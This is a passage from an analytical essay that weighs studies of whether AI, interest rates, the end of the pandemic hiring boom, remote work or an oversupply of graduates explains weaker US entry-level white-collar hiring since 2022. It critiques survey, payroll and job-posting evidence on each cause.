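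This seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell at adopting firms relative to others. The results may differ because Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters by job advertisements for AI specialists, while Ramp and Revelio looked at spending. Growing companies also tend to buy more software and hire more people, even if the software doesn't cause the hiring. And a firm whose junior staff grew 12% while its senior staff grew 20% would still have shifted toward experienced workers. Humlum's figure is hard to reconcile with AI eliminating junior jobs, but it doesn't show that AI created any.

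Employers that have explored using AI report increasing entry-level hiring more often than reducing it. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, by the American education nonprofit Strada, reports a survey of 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders in the spring of 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% reported an increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% a decrease, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). For 2026, 46% again expected an increase and 17% expected a decrease.

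Strada presents these answers as the effect of AI on hiring, so they are judgments about cause rather than counts of people hired. An executive may know that the company hired more graduates last year but not how many it would have hired without AI. The percentages also give every employer equal weight. If 46 small firms each hired one more beginner and 13 large firms each hired ten fewer, total hiring of beginners would fall by 84. According to Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026), the survey covered organizations that hire entry-level employees, so it would presumably miss any that had stopped.

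The answers also depend on who is asked. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) describes a survey of 600 recruiters, one in three of whom said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI.

Executives can report more reliably on the work they assign. In Strada's survey, about four in ten said AI had reduced routine or administrative tasks in entry-level jobs, and a similar share said it had increased analytical work. A third said it had reduced the foundational tasks that build skills. These answers support Sigelman's claim that AI is taking over the tasks beginners learn from. They also cast doubt on his conclusion that employers therefore hire fewer beginners, because some employers may be giving beginners harder work instead.

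### A large decline in a small group

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco, calculated in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* how much these losses could add to national unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey and divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other age and exposure groups rose or held roughly steady.

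The fall of 0.9 points is about 5% of the young people's starting share. People of this age make up only about 9% of the labor force, so even if everyone behind the decline had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage point (9% of 0.9 is 0.08). By the same arithmetic, a decline of 16%, the relative fall that the Stanford economists reported in November 2025, would have raised it by about a quarter of a point.

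The same calculation shows why the Yale index could miss the effect. If all those young people had moved into less exposed occupations, nearly one in a hundred people in their early twenties would have ended up in a different kind of work. But the national totals would have barely changed, and the index would have risen by less than a tenth of a point.

Atkinson and Yamco traced the decline to people entering the labor force, who had become less likely to go straight into an AI-exposed job. Layoffs hadn't risen, and job-finding rates among the unemployed had fallen in every age and exposure group. This fits Sigelman's account of missing hires, though Atkinson and Yamco caution that education or another factor associated with exposure might be responsible.

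More recent research from other Federal Reserve banks weakens the claim that AI has had no visible effect on unemployment. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (August 2026), Borovičková and Macaluso reported that the chances of finding work had fallen more for unemployed people from highly exposed occupations. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (November 2026), Kaymak found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs faster.

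These findings are hard to reconcile with the Yale update from October. They don't show a large national effect, and a correlation between unemployment and exposure to AI doesn't prove that AI is the cause. But we can no longer be confident that unemployment has risen equally in exposed and unexposed jobs.

### What this means for Sigelman's claims

Most of all, this evidence weakens the 2025 report's case for structural change. That case rested on graduates losing ground to less educated workers between 2018–19 and the two years to June 2025. EPI and Fairlie and Wu start their comparisons in 2022 or later, and find little or no further loss relative to young people without degrees. If all these findings are right, graduates lost most of that ground before ChatGPT appeared. The change could still be structural, but AI would be unlikely to have caused most of it.

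The findings also weaken the suggestion that underemployment has become much worse. EPI, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than in 2017.

The institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs may be compatible with EPI's growth figures, even though they seem to conflict, because the two probably cover different workers. EPI's professional group includes nurses and teachers, whose numbers can grow while office employment shrinks. The Yale results don't rule out the estimate either, since 1.5 million is only about 1% of US workers.

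These national studies do little to refute Sigelman's narrower claim that employers in some fields want experienced people for work they once gave to beginners, because none of them measures how much experience employers demand. They don't refute his warning about a future shortage of experts either, because the people who would be missing in the 2030s are only now failing to get their first jobs.

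## Whether AI or something else explains the weak market for beginners

Most researchers on both sides accept that employers have slowed their hiring of young people for office work since 2022, but they disagree about the cause. Besides AI, the main proposed causes are interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, remote work and an oversupply of graduates. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern from the one Sigelman expects.

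### Interest rates

The argument for interest rates rests mainly on dates. Its fullest statement comes from two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, who used 238 million US job advertisements collected by Lightcast, the company Sigelman once ran. The main events in their account are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
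| March–April 2022 | Postings in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peak, then fall sharply |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI lets companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| June 2023 | Almost half of the decline among young software and customer service workers has already happened |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT with privacy terms for companies |

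For AI to have caused the early part of the decline, firms would have had to redesign their work around an unreliable chatbot within about six months. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next half-year. Iscenko and Curto Millet think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases are a likelier cause. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and those industries employ about 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. Both work for Google, which sells AI and presumably has an interest in AI not being blamed for the shortage of jobs, but readers can check the dates independently.

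They also explain why a general hiring slowdown might look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter while the older groups stay the same size.

A general hiring freeze could distort even the payroll study's within-firm comparison, which should cancel out its effects. If a bank stops hiring both cleaners and bookkeepers, some cleaners it hired at 19 will turn 22 and refill the study's youngest group. Few bookkeepers start before 22, so their youngest group shrinks more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed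 and unexposed workers start at more similar ages. Aging is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

Unemployment insurance claims also support the timing argument. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation and state. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT appeared. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after November 2022 when the model left out interest rates. Once the model let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, the post-ChatGPT effect was no longer significant and added almost nothing to the model's fit.

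I would not read that last result as proof that interest rates were the cause, because it comes from only one episode. Rates rose in 2022 and 2023 and stayed fairly high while AI was spreading, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. Unemployment claims were also unusually low in early 2022, so some of the rise was a return to normal. But AI can't have caused the part of the rise that came before ChatGPT, unless employers were acting on something other than ChatGPT.

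Levanon's idea that employers act on what they expect AI to do could explain a decline that began early, but not one that began before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment that counts against this idea. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans to match.

The payroll researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. They found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive than others, because rates affect occupations such as construction most. In the August 2026 revision, the relative decline in the most exposed jobs was 17.8 percentage points after adjusting for this sensitivity and 17.9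 without the adjustment.

This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same underlying research to support their own argument, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard.

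When the Stanford economists controlled for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other factors. This division of the period is sensible, though it relies on the within-firm estimates that the August revision weakened. It counts against the 2025 report's phrase "structural—not cyclical", at least as a description of 2022 and 2023, but is consistent with Sigelman's broader claim that AI is one of several drivers.

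A weak economy also explains some things that AI can't. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already Here* (2026) points to a slowdown in seasonal hiring of teenagers, whose summer jobs AI barely affects. So young people have some trouble finding work of all kinds, and only the extra trouble in jobs exposed to AI needs a separate explanation.

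### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

In the payroll data, the relative decline for the most exposed young workers is 19.3 points in the full sample, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. This counts against the explanation that employers were simply correcting for having hired too many people in the pandemic, because the decline would then be concentrated in technology, where the boom was greatest. It also counts against the explanation that the decline came from a 2022 tax change, which some people blame for the slump in programming jobs because it stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

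A correction should also stop once it has undone the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked a set of firms from 2018 and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. By November 2022, this relative employment was back to roughly its 2018–19 level. It kept falling, to about 17 points below that level by June 2026.

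Companies that regret hiring too many people may hire too few for a while, but three and a half years is a long time for such an overcorrection. The boom's recruits also don't seem to have just aged into the next group. If they had, employment of people aged 26 to 30 should have grown unusually fast in exposed jobs, but it grew no faster there than in other jobs.

These figures also allow a rough test of Sigelman's claim that AI is an "accelerant". The relative position of exposed young workers fell by a little over 5 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022, and by a little under 5 points a year afterward, so the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT arrived. But the earlier fall undid a temporary gain, while the later one took these workers below where they had started. That pattern fits a new cause, not necessarily AI, better than an old trend speeding up.

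The boom matters more for the institute's own estimate of missing white-collar jobs, which includes technology. Irwin and Brown reported that this estimate comes with a caveat about pandemic hiring.

### Remote work

Managers find it harder to train people they don't sit near, so they have a reason other than AI to avoid beginners. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, New York Fed economist Emanuel (2026) and co-authors Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais used the Current Population Survey to compare occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering, with those they can't, such as mechanical engineering.

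Among graduates under 29, average unemployment rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise came from jobs that people can do remotely, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In other jobs, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed again. Emanuel and co-authors calculate that remote work can explain 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment.

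Sixty-four percent of a 0.6-point rise is about 0.4 points. Other figures show much bigger increases. The New York Fed (2026) put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026, though single months are noisier than averages over several years. The authors also call the 64% a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It seems to attribute the whole difference between the two kinds of job to remote work. If so, it also includes the effect of anything else that hurt young office workers after 2020.

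Their evidence from a Fortune 500 company covers only that company, but it is harder to attribute to interest rates or AI. Employees who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and young employees lost the most when they were separated. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened. The exception was teams spread across locations, where it kept choosing experienced people. Interest rates were the same for both kinds of team, and presumably so was access to AI.

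Emanuel and co-authors also compared jobs with similar AI exposure and still found the age gap in jobs that people can do remotely. But their comparison ends in 2024, about when the payroll researchers think AI's effect becomes visible. Harrington told NPR, in a story carried by LAist, that the picture could change over the next few years.

Fairlie and Wu later tested whether unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to the availability of remote work in it. They report some evidence of a relationship with remote work, which suggests that the New York Fed pattern hasn't disappeared. Both studies classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has only worked in a café counts as a food service worker, even if she is applying to banks.

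*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the AI explanation. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in early-career hiring when considered alone. But the same jobs tend to score high on both, and when Lambert and Schindler put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained while the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

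Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same model on their payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, the share of new hires who were young had fallen 1.5 percentage points more since 2019 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. They found no separate decline associated with remote work. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job. The Brynjolfsson result also has a weakness, because the junior share in exposed occupations was 0.6 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, which AI can't explain.

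Some jobs, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are highly exposed to AI but offer little scope for remote work, which helps separate the effects of the two. In the payroll data, among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, which remote work wouldn't explain. Adjusting for remote work across all occupations reduces the relative decline only from 17.9 points to between 15 and 17.

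Remote work and AI may also work together to weaken the market for beginners. In the Forked Lightning newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could then take over. If he is right, the weak market can't be neatly attributed to one or the other.

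Remote work isn't among the four drivers in the 2025 report, but on this evidence it should have been. It would count as structural, since a stronger economy wouldn't bring everyone back to the office. So Sigelman could be right that the change is lasting and still be overstating AI's role in it.

### Too many graduates

If there is a "graduate glut," the number of new graduates should be growing, or more of them should be working in jobs that don't need a degree. The number of new graduates hasn't grown much. American colleges awarded about two million bachelor's degrees a year both shortly before and shortly after the pandemic. A steady flow can still add to the total number of degree holders, but it can't easily explain a sudden change after 2022.

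About four in ten recent graduates were underemployed in early 2026, according to McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI*. But EPI points out that the rate has risen only slightly in three years.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for young people without degrees. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed* reports that the New York Fed economists found a similar remote-work pattern among them. If surplus graduates were taking their jobs, underemployment should have risen more than it has.

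Still, only the adjustment for education greatly weakens the payroll result. It cuts the decline from 18 points to 9 among firms followed since 2018, as noted earlier, and from 19 points to 6 in the larger set followed since 2021, where the decline is no longer statistically significant. However, exposed graduate jobs are hard to compare with equally educated jobs that have little exposure to AI, because hardly any exist. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have degrees.

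Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention disrupted schooling during the pandemic as another possible cause of the weak market for beginners. This would make recent graduates less attractive to employers even if their number had not grown.

The evidence conflicts on which graduates suffer. Frank and colleagues used millions of course syllabuses and found that graduates who had studied more of what language models can do found their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. The Census Bureau study of majors found instead that graduates of exposed majors lost the most. The Census study is probably the better guide to who couldn't find work, because it includes people with no job, while Frank and colleagues left out anyone who hadn't started a job within three years. Frank and colleagues also relied on estimated salaries.

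The glut of graduates has the weakest support of the causes Sigelman gives. A fall in demand for graduates would fit the figures better than a large increase in supply, but that leaves open what reduced demand.

### What would tell the causes apart

Comparing advertisements for junior and senior posts in the same occupations ought to be a good test of Sigelman's claim, because higher interest rates should reduce both, while the mechanism he describes should mainly reduce the junior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, both had fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, and junior postings had stabilized sooner. This seems to conflict with the finding of Sigelman's institute that the share of advertisements open to beginners fell sharply in software, data analysis and consulting. But Lightcast infers seniority from titles and descriptions,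 while the institute counts the years of experience requested, so a "junior analyst" post that asks for four years' experience could be junior by the first measure but not by the second. Until someone applies both measures to the same advertisements, this test doesn't clearly favor Sigelman.

Sigelman's claim about the kind of AI use has better support. The payroll researchers found that young workers fare worse where people hand tasks over to Claude, and they found the same when they repeated the analysis with usage data from September 2025 to April 2026. None of the rival explanations obviously predicts this pattern.

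The résumé study, which compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, supports Sigelman. But companies choose whether to adopt, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to take up generative AI. A fall in junior hiring at adopters could therefore partly be an effect of remote work. Comparing states has the same weakness. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most and fell least in those that use it little, but the heavy users may also be the states with the most technology firms and remote jobs. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, which publicizes Lambert and Schindler's paper, itself calls for detailed data on workplace AI use to separate the effects of AI and remote work.

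The Fed stopped raising interest rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024. If high rates were the main cause, the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers should have stopped growing by now, allowing for some delay. But in the payroll data it grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026. This is the best evidence for Sigelman's view that the problem is lasting, but it doesn't distinguish AI from remote work, which has also outlasted the rate increases.

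Returns to the office could distinguish the effect of remote work from that of AI. If remote work is what discourages employers from hiring beginners, companies that bring their staff back should start hiring them again, as the company in the New York Fed study did. Bringing staff back won't help beginners much if AI has taken over the work they used to do.
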